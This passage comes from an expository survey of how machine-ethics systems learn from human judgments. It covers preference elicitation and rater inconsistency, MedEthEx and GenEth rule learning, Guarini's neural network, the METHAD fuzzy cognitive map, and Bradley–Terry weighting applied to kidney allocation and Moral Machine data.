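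Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose a finer classification for the human ratings that developers use to train language models:

- Some people have no opinion and answer only because someone asked. A builder should exclude these answers or give them less weight.
- Others make up a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Their answers carry some information, but call for better questions and cautious use.
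- Some answers are products of the question's wording or layout, so the builder should fix the question.
- Genuine preferences stay much the same when the question returns later or in different words, and are suitable for training.

A person who misreads a question the same way every time will look perfectly steady, so passing a repetition test does not prove that they understood it. The choice of whom to exclude can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from an experiment on ratings of harm, the majority's classification reversed for 18.6% of prompts. In the kidney studies, unsteady participants used more features, so excluding them would favour people who base their decisions on one or two.

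The simplest remedy for noise is to ask each question several times and use the majority answer. If a single answer differs from the person's usual one 20% of the time, the majority of three independent answers differs about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. This requires three or five times as many questions, and it doesn't help when a person has no leaning at all. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is enough when preferences are clear or when 80% to 90% stability will do, but not for decisions as grave as who gets a kidney. Repeating only the close cases requires fewer questions, and those cases also show most precisely where a person draws the line.

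When a person has really changed their mind, the builder should train on the later answers and ask again from time to time. Averaging the old and new answers would be wrong because it may produce a view the person never held. When it's unclear why someone's answers conflict, the builder can show them the answers and ask which one they stand by.

### Letting people decline to choose

Some people waver because they would rather not choose. Most surveys miss this because they offer only two answers. McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney in 15 cases. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30% of their answers.

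Dropping the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, misestimates how people would vote if forced to choose. In the forced survey, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. Dropping the coin flips gives 89%, and splitting them gives 77%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced. So they leaned one way, but not strongly enough to want to decide on that basis.

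Forcing people to choose can be unfair to particular patients. If the only difference between two patients is that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker. Given the option, most would rather flip a coin. A system trained on the forced answers would rank the heavier drinker lower every time because of a difference that most people did not want to act on.

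In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for indecision. In the simplest, people flip a coin when the patients seem nearly equal. Let d be the difference between the patients' scores and λ a number for how readily the person resorts to a coin. The probability of a coin flip is then

e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d).

With λ = 1, this gives 58% for equal patients and 27% when d = 2. This model fitted best for 27% of the participants who ever flipped a coin. For another 21%, the best model was one in which people flip a coin when both patients have a strong claim. The fits are weak evidence of anyone's motives, because the models were trained on only 20 answers per person and an implausible model, in which people flip a coin when the patients are very different, also did fairly well.

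Clark and colleagues left out a "cannot decide" option. Many people in their pilot interviews felt uncomfortable choosing who should get a transplant, and might have used the option to avoid stating a preference they did have. This is a serious objection to offering it. Their other reason, that doctors have to give the kidney to someone, is weaker, because a coin flip would also settle who gets it.

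The wording of the option may matter too. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), 26 people compared the overall results of heart allocation policies, such as years of life gained and deaths on the waiting list, and could answer "too close to call". The algorithm treated this answer as evidence that the person valued the two results about equally. After about 40 questions per person, the learned weights matched 75.8% of the answers to ten further questions each, or 80.0% when "too close to call" answers were excluded.

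Participants chose "too close to call" for only 12 of those 260 further questions, far less often than McElfresh and colleagues' participants chose a coin flip. The surveys differ in too many ways to say why, but one difference is that "too close to call" is a judgment about value, while flipping a coin is a way of deciding. Someone may think that one patient's claim is slightly stronger and still prefer a lottery.

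A builder can separate these meanings by offering several ways to decline. If a respondent picks "Their claims are equal", the system should score the patients alike. If they pick "leave it to chance", it should draw lots. "I need to know more" suggests that a feature is missing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave language models a coin-flip option and, in another experiment, alternatives such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". To address Clark and colleagues' objection, the builder can then ask everyone who declines which patient they would choose if they had to, and record both answers.

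## Learning from a few cases judged by experts

Some systems that learn from a few cases judged by experts produce a principle that people can read. Others adjust the weights in a neural network until its outputs match the experts' verdicts, without producing a readable principle.

### Four verdicts on refused treatment

MedEthEx advises healthcare workers on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues took the correct answers from the project's own ethicist and from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

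The user grades both actions from −2 to +2 on nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. For beneficence, −2 means the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly. For respect for autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting gets +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if the worker doubts it.

The program then subtracts the grades of the worse action from those of the better one. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his religion forbids medication. The right answer is to accept his refusal. Accepting has the grades (−2, −2, +2) and trying again to change his mind has (+2, +2, −1), so the difference is (−4, −4, 3). Accepting does much worse on the first two duties and better on autonomy.

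MedEthEx learned from this case and three others:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Medicine that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
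| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The domain has only 18 cases (3 × 3 × 2). The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the possible gain in quality of life has three similar levels, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not.

### How the algorithm finds a principle

Inductive logic programming learns rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this conclusion follows". The builder supplies positive examples, where the conclusion is true, and negative examples, where it is false. The learned rules must cover every positive example and no negative one. In MedEthEx, the conclusion is that one action is preferable to another. Each verdict gives a positive example, such as (−4, −4, 3), and swapping the two actions turns it into a negative one, (4, 4, −3).

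The algorithm takes a positive example and builds a clause around it, making the clause as general as it can without covering a negative example. A clause consists of a lower bound for each duty. For the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2), the algorithm has to exclude two negative examples in particular:

- The reversed virus case is (0, 2, −2). It differs from the chemotherapy case only on nonmaleficence, so the clause must require at least 1 on that duty.
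- The reversed antibiotic case is (4, 4, −3). It scores higher on the first two duties, so only a bound of −2 on autonomy can exclude it.

These two bounds also exclude the other negative examples, so beneficence needs no bound and stays at −4, the lowest possible value. Repeating the procedure gives four clauses, and an action is preferable if it meets all the bounds in any one of them. The labels in this table are descriptive:

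| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full autonomy | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Little at stake | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3. Preventable harm | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4. Large benefit | −4 | 3 | −2 |

The worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the decision.

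Anderson and colleagues report that these clauses also cover the 14 cases that MedEthEx had not seen. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12 of the 14 follow from the training verdicts by a common-sense rule: an action that is preferable in one case should still be preferable in a case where it does at least as well on every duty. The other two cases are refusals that are not fully autonomous and would lead to moderate or severe harm but no loss of quality of life. The training verdicts don't settle either case. MedEthEx recommends trying again in both because no negative example required the algorithm to set a bound on beneficence. The builders' conclusion that preventing harm counts for more than doing good depends on one of these two cases.

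The example also shows why they did not simply give each duty a weight. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b). The chemotherapy case requires n + b > a, and therefore 4(n + b) > 4a. Together they require 3a > 4a, which is impossible when a is positive. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties, but no weighted sum with positive weights could reproduce its training verdicts.

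A weighted sum of the grades fails here because a doubtful decision and a fully autonomous one are only one grade apart, but the moral difference between them is very large. A builder could match all 18 verdicts with a weighted sum by adding a separate yes-or-no feature for full autonomy and giving it a very large weight. But the builder would need to know beforehand that full autonomy is special, whereas inductive logic programming learned the threshold from the examples.

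### One grade that reverses the verdict

Suppose a patient refuses an operation that would probably prevent severe harm and would also relieve some long-standing discomfort. The patient is in pain and taking strong medication, so the doctor doubts that the decision is fully autonomous. Trying again has the grades (+2, +1, −1) and accepting the refusal has (−2, −1, +1), so trying again is ahead by (4, 2, −2). This difference meets all three bounds of the preventable-harm clause, so MedEthEx recommends trying again.

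A colleague examines the same patient, thinks the decision is fully autonomous and enters +2 instead of +1 for accepting it. The difference between trying again and accepting becomes (4, 2, −3), which fails the autonomy bound in every clause. The reverse difference, (−4, −2, 3), satisfies the full-autonomy clause, so the recommendation changes to accepting, even though the operation and its benefits are the same.

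In seven of the nine combinations of possible harm and possible benefit, the verdict depends on whether the user grades the refusal as fully autonomous. If the user does, MedEthEx recommends accepting the refusal, however great the possible harm. In the other two combinations, little enough is at stake that it recommends accepting the refusal either way.

Anderson and colleagues think this is morally correct, because patients should control what happens to their own bodies. Applying it is difficult. A fully autonomous decision requires that the patient understand the situation well enough and be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as family pressure or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears. These conditions come in degrees, but the user has to reduce them to a yes or a no. The design includes an interface that works out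 the grades from answers to a series of questions. This might make users more consistent, but the interface would still need a cutoff between yes and no. A builder could have the program try both grades and warn the user when the recommendation depends on the choice.

The clauses can also conflict outside their original domain. Suppose a patient would accept either of two treatments, one that would prevent severe harm and another that would greatly improve the patient's quality of life. Subtracting the second treatment's duty scores from the first's gives (4, −4, 0), so the preventable-harm clause makes the first preferable. The reverse subtraction gives (−4, 4, 0), so the large-benefit clause makes the second preferable. This cannot happen in the original 18 cases, but Anderson and colleagues planned to try the principle on other dilemmas involving the same duties. They also hold that a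 good ethical theory must not make the same action both right and wrong.

### GenEth and the car that might take over

MedEthEx's builders fixed its duties and their scales in advance, whereas GenEth develops them during a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is better, names the relevant features and grades them. The program then infers a duty to maximise each feature present in the better action and to minimise each feature present in the worse one.

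In the first case, there is an object ahead, the driver moves into a clear lane, and the car should leave the driver in control. The features are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and the actions differ on them by (0, 0, 2). GenEth starts with a rule so general that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the lower bounds until the rule no longer covers the negative example, (0, 0, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy from −2 to −1 is enough. An action now counts as preferable unless it does much worse on autonomy.

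In the second case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take control, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). No single set of bounds can cover both positive examples and exclude both negative ones, so GenEth adds a clause. An action is now preferable if it is clearly better at staying in lane, or if it is not much worse at either staying in lane or respecting autonomy.

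The other four cases bring in two new features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people:

- A driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere.
- A driver brakes for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The car should take control.
- A driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take control.
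- A driver is about to hit a person and has not braked, and the car should take control.

From all six cases, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. It is at least one grade better at staying in lane.
2. It is at least one grade better at preventing a collision.
3. It is at least one grade better at preventing imminent harm to people.
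4. It is at least one grade better at keeping to the speed limit and at most one grade worse at preventing imminent harm.
5. It is at most one grade worse on each of four duties: staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

Anderson and Anderson say that a principle drawn from so few cases does not cover everything such a car should do, and that more cases would probably refine it. In a test covering this domain and three others, ethicists agreed with about 88% of GenEth's answers.

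This principle needs more cases. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back, hitting the pedestrian. Taking control is preferable under the first clause because it is better at staying in lane, while leaving the driver in control is preferable under the third because it is better at preventing harm. GenEth treats two actions that are each preferable to the other as equally good, so its principle ranks hitting the pedestrian and missing them equally. If the ethicist entered this case, the algorithm would have to add a bound on harm to the first clause, which would break the tie.

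The other example is mild speeding. The ethicist judged a driver who was far over the limit and graded the two actions +2 and −2, a difference of 4. Nobody supplied a verdict on mild speeding, so the algorithm set the bound at 1. If a user grades mild speeding as +1 and −1, the difference is 2, and the car takes control. That decision may or may not be right, but it is based on a verdict about someone driving much faster.

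### What GenEth does when verdicts conflict

Suppose GenEth so far has only two features, the driver's autonomy and the speed limit, each graded +1 or −1. The ethicist enters the case of the driver rushing to hospital and says the car should not interfere. The ethicist then enters the case of a driver who is speeding for no reason and says the car should take control. The two cases have the same grades but opposite verdicts.

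GenEth detects this contradiction and prompts the ethicist to resolve it. If both verdicts are right, a feature may be missing, here the danger to the passenger, or the scale may be too coarse, for instance if one driver is going much faster than the other. The ethicist then adds a feature or widens the scale, and GenEth updates its description of the earlier cases. The driving example needed both changes. Imminent harm was added as a feature after the hospital case, and the scales for collisions and harm were widened after the hay bale case, from a range of −1 to +1 to a range of −2 to +2.

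This is useful because people often apply a distinction before they can say what it is. Anderson and Anderson add that it helps locate disagreements between ethicists, who may have noticed different features, or graded or weighted them differently.

The check compares only cases that someone has entered, so it would miss the problem with the swerving driver, where two clauses of the learned principle conflict. It also can't tell a real distinction from an excuse. Any two real cases differ in countless ways, so an ethicist who has made a mistake can always name a new feature and keep both verdicts. A builder can guard against this by asking whether the new feature affects the verdict in any other case. If it doesn't, it is probably an excuse.

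### Other ways to learn a readable rule

The Andersons used the same approach in EthEl, which Dyoub and colleagues describe as a system mainly for reminding eldercare patients to take their medication. The grades change with time. Skipping a dose may be harmless at first and dangerous several hours later, so under the same principle the robot may rightly leave the patient alone at noon but have to act in the evening. In GenEth's design, the principle does not track time, so another part of the system has to estimate how strongly each duty currently applies and how certain that estimate is.

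In 2014, Azad-Manjiri used a decision tree instead of inductive logic programming to build an adviser for healthcare workers, also based on the principles of biomedical ethics. A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The learning algorithm, C4.5, chooses the questions that best separate the training cases with different verdicts. A tree for MedEthEx's domain could be very short:

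1. Is the decision fully autonomous? If so, accept it.
2. If not, would accepting it allow any harm? If so, try again.
3. If not, would treatment greatly improve the patient's quality of life? If so, try again. If not, accept.

This decision tree gives the same answers as MedEthEx's four clauses in all 18 cases, and some readers will find it easier to follow. A tree also can't recommend both actions, because every case follows a single path. Anderson and Anderson still prefer inductive logic programming. When they built a decision tree from their driving cases, the rule it produced covered fewer cases outside the training set and was harder to understand.

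Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) replaced the ethicists with the public. In their framework, policymakers write short stories in which values conflict, ask people what should happen, and use machine learning to extract principles from the answers. These principles can summarize the policy that the public's choices imply, and they are easier to debate than a table of survey percentages. However, a learner that must cover every positive example and no negative one treats a 53% majority the same as a unanimous verdict, unless the builder leaves out close votes or records the size of the majority.

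The training examples can also describe relations between things instead of grades. Dyoub and colleagues work on customer-service chatbots, whose codes of ethics contain general terms such as honesty but no rules for applying them. A trainer supplies the facts of a conversation and an ethical evaluation, and the system learns a more detailed rule through inductive logic programming. The system also receives background knowledge, the facts and rules that its builder already accepts. This is one reason the method can generalise from few examples, but any mistake in the background knowledge can carry over into the learned rules.

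### Guarini's network for killing and letting die

Marcello Guarini's network classifies actions without producing a principle. The first version, from 2006, labeled cases of killing or allowing someone to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the motive and the consequences.

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct verdict and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In 2013, Guarini described a later version with 8 input units, 24 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit trained to give 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones. Another 24 units store the previous state of the hidden units, giving the network a short-term memory.

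The network needs this memory because it reads a case one phrase at a time. The people are always called Jack and Jill, the action is killing or allowing to die, and there are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini compared two ways of training. In the first, the network classified a case only after the last phrase. In the second, it also classified the incomplete case after each phrase, such as "Jill kills Jack" before it read that she acted in self-defence. The second method was always faster, and some networks could learn only that way. Networks with fewer than 24 hidden units did not train reliably.

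This version used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The training verdicts included a philosophically disputed pair: it was permissible to let someone die to be free of an imposed burden, but not to kill someone for the same reason. Guarini analysed the hidden units' state for each case and found that the network had arranged the cases so that one dimension largely separated the permissible from the impermissible. The network developed this arrangement while learning the verdicts, without information about which cases were alike.

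Guarini's 2006 work also used a second network to look for contrasting pairs, cases that differ in one feature but have opposite verdicts. For example, Jill might have the same motive and bring about the same consequence in two cases, but kill Jack in one and allow him to die in the other. If the verdicts differ, someone has to decide whether the difference between killing and allowing to die justifies them or one verdict should change. GenEth requires a similar decision only when cases with identical descriptions have conflicting verdicts. Looking for pairs that differ in one feature finds more conflicts worth examining, though most may turn out to be justified.

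Howard and Muntean (2017) take the idea of learning without rules further in their design for an artificial moral agent. They argue that moral agents should learn patterns from data on human behaviour and gradually develop dispositions, much as virtue ethics describes the formation of good character. Their design combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, which creates many variants of a network, keeps the best performers and produces new variants from them. They illustrate it with a dilemma about a lifeboat that cannot hold everyone. The method can change a network's structure as well as its weights, so the builder does not have to choose the number of units in advance, but this makes the network's decisions even harder to explain to the people they affect.

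### METHAD, a map of linked concepts

METHAD advises on whether to carry out, continue or stop a medical treatment. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues wanted it to cover more than MedEthEx's single dilemma, in which the law already protects a competent patient's right to refuse treatment. They left out the duty of justice because there is no agreed theory of how to share out medical resources.

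METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of concepts, or nodes, joined by weighted links. Its map has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes represent facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, others represent the duties, and one gives the recommendation. A positive link means that more of one concept leads to more of another, and a negative link means it leads to less. The user answers up to 20 questions about matters such as the patient's health, the likely effects of treatment, and the patient's willingness to take risks and capacity to decide.

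Each node adds up its weighted inputs, and an S-shaped function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient is an adult and is fully able to decide. Both facts have the value 1, and their links to the autonomy node have weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The total is 1.2, and a common S-shaped function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns it into about 0.77. The node passes this value on through its own links, and all the nodes in the map repeat the calculation until the values settle. A final output near 0 means strong opposition to the treatment, and one near 1 means strong support.

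A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts with random sets of weights and tests how closely each reproduces the ethicists' answers. It combines the best sets to make a new generation, adds occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results stop improving or are good enough. The ethicists chose which concepts to include and which to link, so the algorithm only had to find the strength of each link. In *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) suggest using the model for informal guidance and teaching.

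The training cases came from published collections in medical ethics. Many included a suggested solution. For the rest, the institute's ethics team decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. The training target was therefore the usual advice of such committees, and Meier and colleagues do not claim that this advice is objectively correct.

They had 69 cases. They divided these into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, rotating the parts so that each served once as the test. Because genetic algorithms involve chance, they trained ten models for each division and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval of the treatment. METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases, but the results varied by type of case:

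| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

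The three mental health cases are too few to support any conclusion about that category. The drop from 87% to 60% for futile treatment is more informative, because it suggests that the map was fitted to particular training cases and not to what they had in common. The percentages also depend on the cut-off. An output of 0.45 counts as disagreement if the ethicists' answer is 0.6, but an output of 0.55 counts as agreement if their answer is 1.0. The average gap between METHAD's outputs and the ethicists' answers was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

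### How METHAD first failed on refusals

Despite its high score for refusals, METHAD initially failed when a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion. Its support for treating the patient anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists'. If the ethicists' answer was 0.1, for example, METHAD's would have been between 0.4 and 0.7, and at the upper end it would have recommended treatment against the patient's will.

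The problem arose because too few training cases showed what should happen when autonomy and medical benefit conflict. Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that patients usually want treatments with large benefits and little risk, so the two nearly always favoured the same answer. Meier and colleagues reduced the problem by adding variations in which autonomy decides the outcome.

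MedEthEx learned to respect refusals by competent patients from a single example, in which a patient refused an antibiotic. Its algorithm had to cover even an unusual example, and could add a separate clause to do so. METHAD's algorithm fits a single set of weights with a small overall error, so a rare case has little influence. Adding ten copies of the antibiotic case to MedEthEx's training set would change nothing, but METHAD's weights did change when more refusals were added to its training set. Anyone building a map like METHAD's therefore has to check how often each kind of conflict appears in the training set, as well as whether it appears at all.

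Meier and colleagues also created altered versions of their cases, changing one value at a time, so that the algorithm could learn which inputs matter. This is a sensible way to enlarge a small data set, but builders should keep all versions of a case in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the system may be tested on a near copy of a case it was trained on.

### Readability, data and unseen cases

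Readable rules let people trace a verdict to its origin. If GenEth's car takes control from a drifting driver, its builder can point to the clause about staying in lane and the case it came from. Rules can also help people in a way that verdicts alone do not. Dyoub and colleagues cite an experiment outside ethics in which participants could not work out a concept from the data themselves, but could apply the definition an inductive logic programming system had learned.

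This advantage depends on the rule staying short. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a principle surveyable if a person can consciously reason with it, and accepts that the Andersons' method produced one, though in a very limited domain. Meier and colleagues expect that a rule learner would need a long and convoluted list to cover the variety of cases that hospital ethics committees see. Ethicists can check whether each link in their own map has the right sign and a plausible strength, and Meier and colleagues can plot how the recommendation changes as the values settle. But nobody can easily work out from the map's 54 weights what the system will recommend for a new patient. The hidden units in Guarini's network have no assigned meanings, so he needed statistical analysis to interpret them.

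Each system also needed more expert judgment than its number of training cases suggests. MedEthEx could learn from four verdicts because its builders had already reduced the problem to three duties and chosen cases close to where the verdict changes. Four random cases would probably not have been enough. If all four had been fully autonomous refusals, for example, the correct answer would always have been to accept the refusal, and the cases would have provided no evidence about when to try again.

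With so few examples, a single mistake matters more. If the ethicist had recorded "try again" for the patient with the virus, MedEthEx would have had to find a principle that fitted the mistake. A mistake can do less damage in METHAD because its weights don't have to fit every verdict exactly. METHAD can also represent intermediate answers, whereas Meier and colleagues note that logical methods work with true and false and have trouble with less clear-cut data. A builder with a few unanimous verdicts has good reason to learn a rule, but one with many verdicts of mixed quality needs a method that tolerates errors.

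Neither method reliably warns its user about unfamiliar cases. MedEthEx counts at least one action as preferable for every possible combination of differences on its three duties, so it never reports that a case is unlike those it learned from. METHAD outputs a number, and Meier and colleagues suggest that middle values can mark borderline cases for closer attention. But a value near 0.5 means that the considerations balance under the learned weights. If those weights are wrong, as they were for competent refusals, the output may be wrong even when it is far from 0.5.

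A small set of rules is much easier to search for such mistakes before anyone uses it. Each of MedEthEx's three differences can take nine values, from −4 to 4, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. A computer can test them all and list those in which the rules count each action as preferable to the other. An ethicist can then judge the listed cases and add them to the training set. METHAD has 20 inputs, which would give more than a trillion combinations even if each input had only four possible answers. That is too many for anyone to review, so its builders have to choose which ones to test.

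## Learning weights from many people's choices

No short set of rules will fit thousands of choices by hundreds of people, because people contradict one another and sometimes themselves. Builders with this kind of data usually give each feature a weight and search for the weights that best predict the choices. They also have to decide how to combine the judgments of people who weigh the features differently, a decision that builders who rely on a single ethicist can avoid.

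### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score and assumes that people are more likely, though not certain, to choose the option with the higher one. When the options have features, the score is the weighted sum of those features. For two options A and B, the model is

log(P(A) / P(B)) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here P(A) is the probability that someone chooses A, w₁ is the weight of the first feature, and a₁ and b₁ are its values for A and B. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when both choices are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. If d is A's score minus B's, then P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

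Suppose the weights are 0.4 for each child, 0.1 for each year of life gained and −0.3 for each daily drink. Patient A has two children, would gain 10 years and has two drinks a day, so A scores 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.2. Patient B has no children, would gain 15 years and does not drink, so B scores 1.5. The difference is −0.3, and the probability of choosing A is 0.43. If A would gain 14 years instead of 10, A's score rises to 1.6 and the probability to 0.52. A system that always picks the patient more likely to be chosen would then give the kidney to A every time, although the model predicts that people would choose B 48% of the time.

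The weights also set the trade-offs between features. One child counts as much as four years of life, and one daily drink offsets three years. These trade-offs are the same for every patient, so a fifth child adds as much as the first, although many people interviewed did not reason this way.

An algorithm estimates the scores by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 choices for each pair. People pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. In their notation, each patient has a positive score p, and the probability of choosing a over b is p_a / (p_a + p_b). This is the same model, with p equal to e raised to the power of the weighted sum. The best scores for a, b and c are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 choices. The scores cannot match all three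 counts exactly, because the predictions depend only on the ratios between scores, and three scores have only two independent ratios.

### Scores for eight kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped attributes that the US system already used. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health that depends on behaviour had 53 and 5, and other aspects of health had 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth with 18 and 5, so the researchers kept the first three.

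An open question like this measures what comes to mind, which may differ from what people would accept if asked directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that more people might have supported using criminal records if the survey had asked about them.

The 289 people in the main survey then made 8,092 choices between pairs of the eight possible patients:

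| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Light | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Light | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

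Each type of patient here has its own score, with no assumption that the features add up. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version with one weight per feature, in which being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer in remission by 0.29. A 70-year-old light drinker whose cancer is in remission therefore scores 0.09 × 0.29, or about 0.026, close to the 0.024 in the table. (The published list of scores for this version appears to assign six of them to the wrong patients, since as printed they are not products of three such factors.) For these eight patients, a weighted sum describes the public's average preferences well.

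Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that the scores show how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much society gains from a transplant. Even if 90% of people would save a young patient before an old one, the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. An exchange that simply maximised the total score would treat the scores as if they did measure worth. It would save one patient of the top type over four of the second, because four scores of 0.236 add up to less than the top type's score of 1.

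Freedman and colleagues avoid the worst of this by using the scores only to break ties. Even then, the size of the scores could matter. Suppose one solution saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, and another saves two of the second type. The scores in the table favour the first solution, totalling 1.003 to 0.472. Evenly spaced scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, favour the second, 1.998 to 1.993. But when Freedman and colleagues tried these evenly spaced scores in their simulations, almost the same patients got kidneys, so only the order of the patients made much difference when the scores were used to break ties.

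That order moved transplants from the bottom three types to the top three. Almost all of the effect was on hard-to-match pairs, those with a patient of blood type O or a donor of blood type AB.

### Where weighted sums go wrong

Visitors to the Moral Machine website see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups should die. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of characters, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog, who may be passengers in the car or pedestrians crossing legally or illegally. Each session has 13 of the millions of possible dilemmas.

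Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15.2 million of the choices, all between two groups of pedestrians. They fitted several models to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each kind of character | 71.9% |
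| Character values and both penalties | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most popular answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is the upper limit for any model that gives everyone the same answer to a dilemma. The remaining 20% mostly reflects disagreement between people. The weighted sum has only 22 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 3,000 in the network, but it came within about one percentage point of the network. It also did better than the network when there was little data, so someone building a system from a few thousand choices has good reason to start with a weighted sum.

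However, a model that is accurate on average can still make large errors on one kind of case. In some dilemmas, the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing both counted against the person, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. In one such dilemma, 25% of respondents let the person die, but the weighted sum predicted that 66% would.

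Agrawal and colleagues found this error by looking for cases where the weighted sum and the neural network disagreed most. They added a rule that humans come before animals, then found that it failed for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, people chose to save a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save other humans over a dog. After four rounds of additions, the formula predicted choices as accurately as the network and was still readable. Some of that accuracy comes from copying people's contempt for criminals, which a builder might not want in a car. Because the formula is readable, the builder can see the exception and remove it.

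Adding the same person to both sides also can't change a weighted sum's verdict, because the extra value cancels out, but it sometimes changes people's judgments. Respondents were lenient towards a child crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was crossing with the child, even if an identical adult had been added to the other side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who don't know better, but not adults.

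Comparing a model with the network instead of the raw data also helps because even a very large survey contains strange results. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice. The gap is too large to be chance and is more likely a fault in the data. A system that looked up the most popular answer would repeat the error, while a model that shares its weights across dilemmas would be largely unaffected.

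### Estimating a person and a group together

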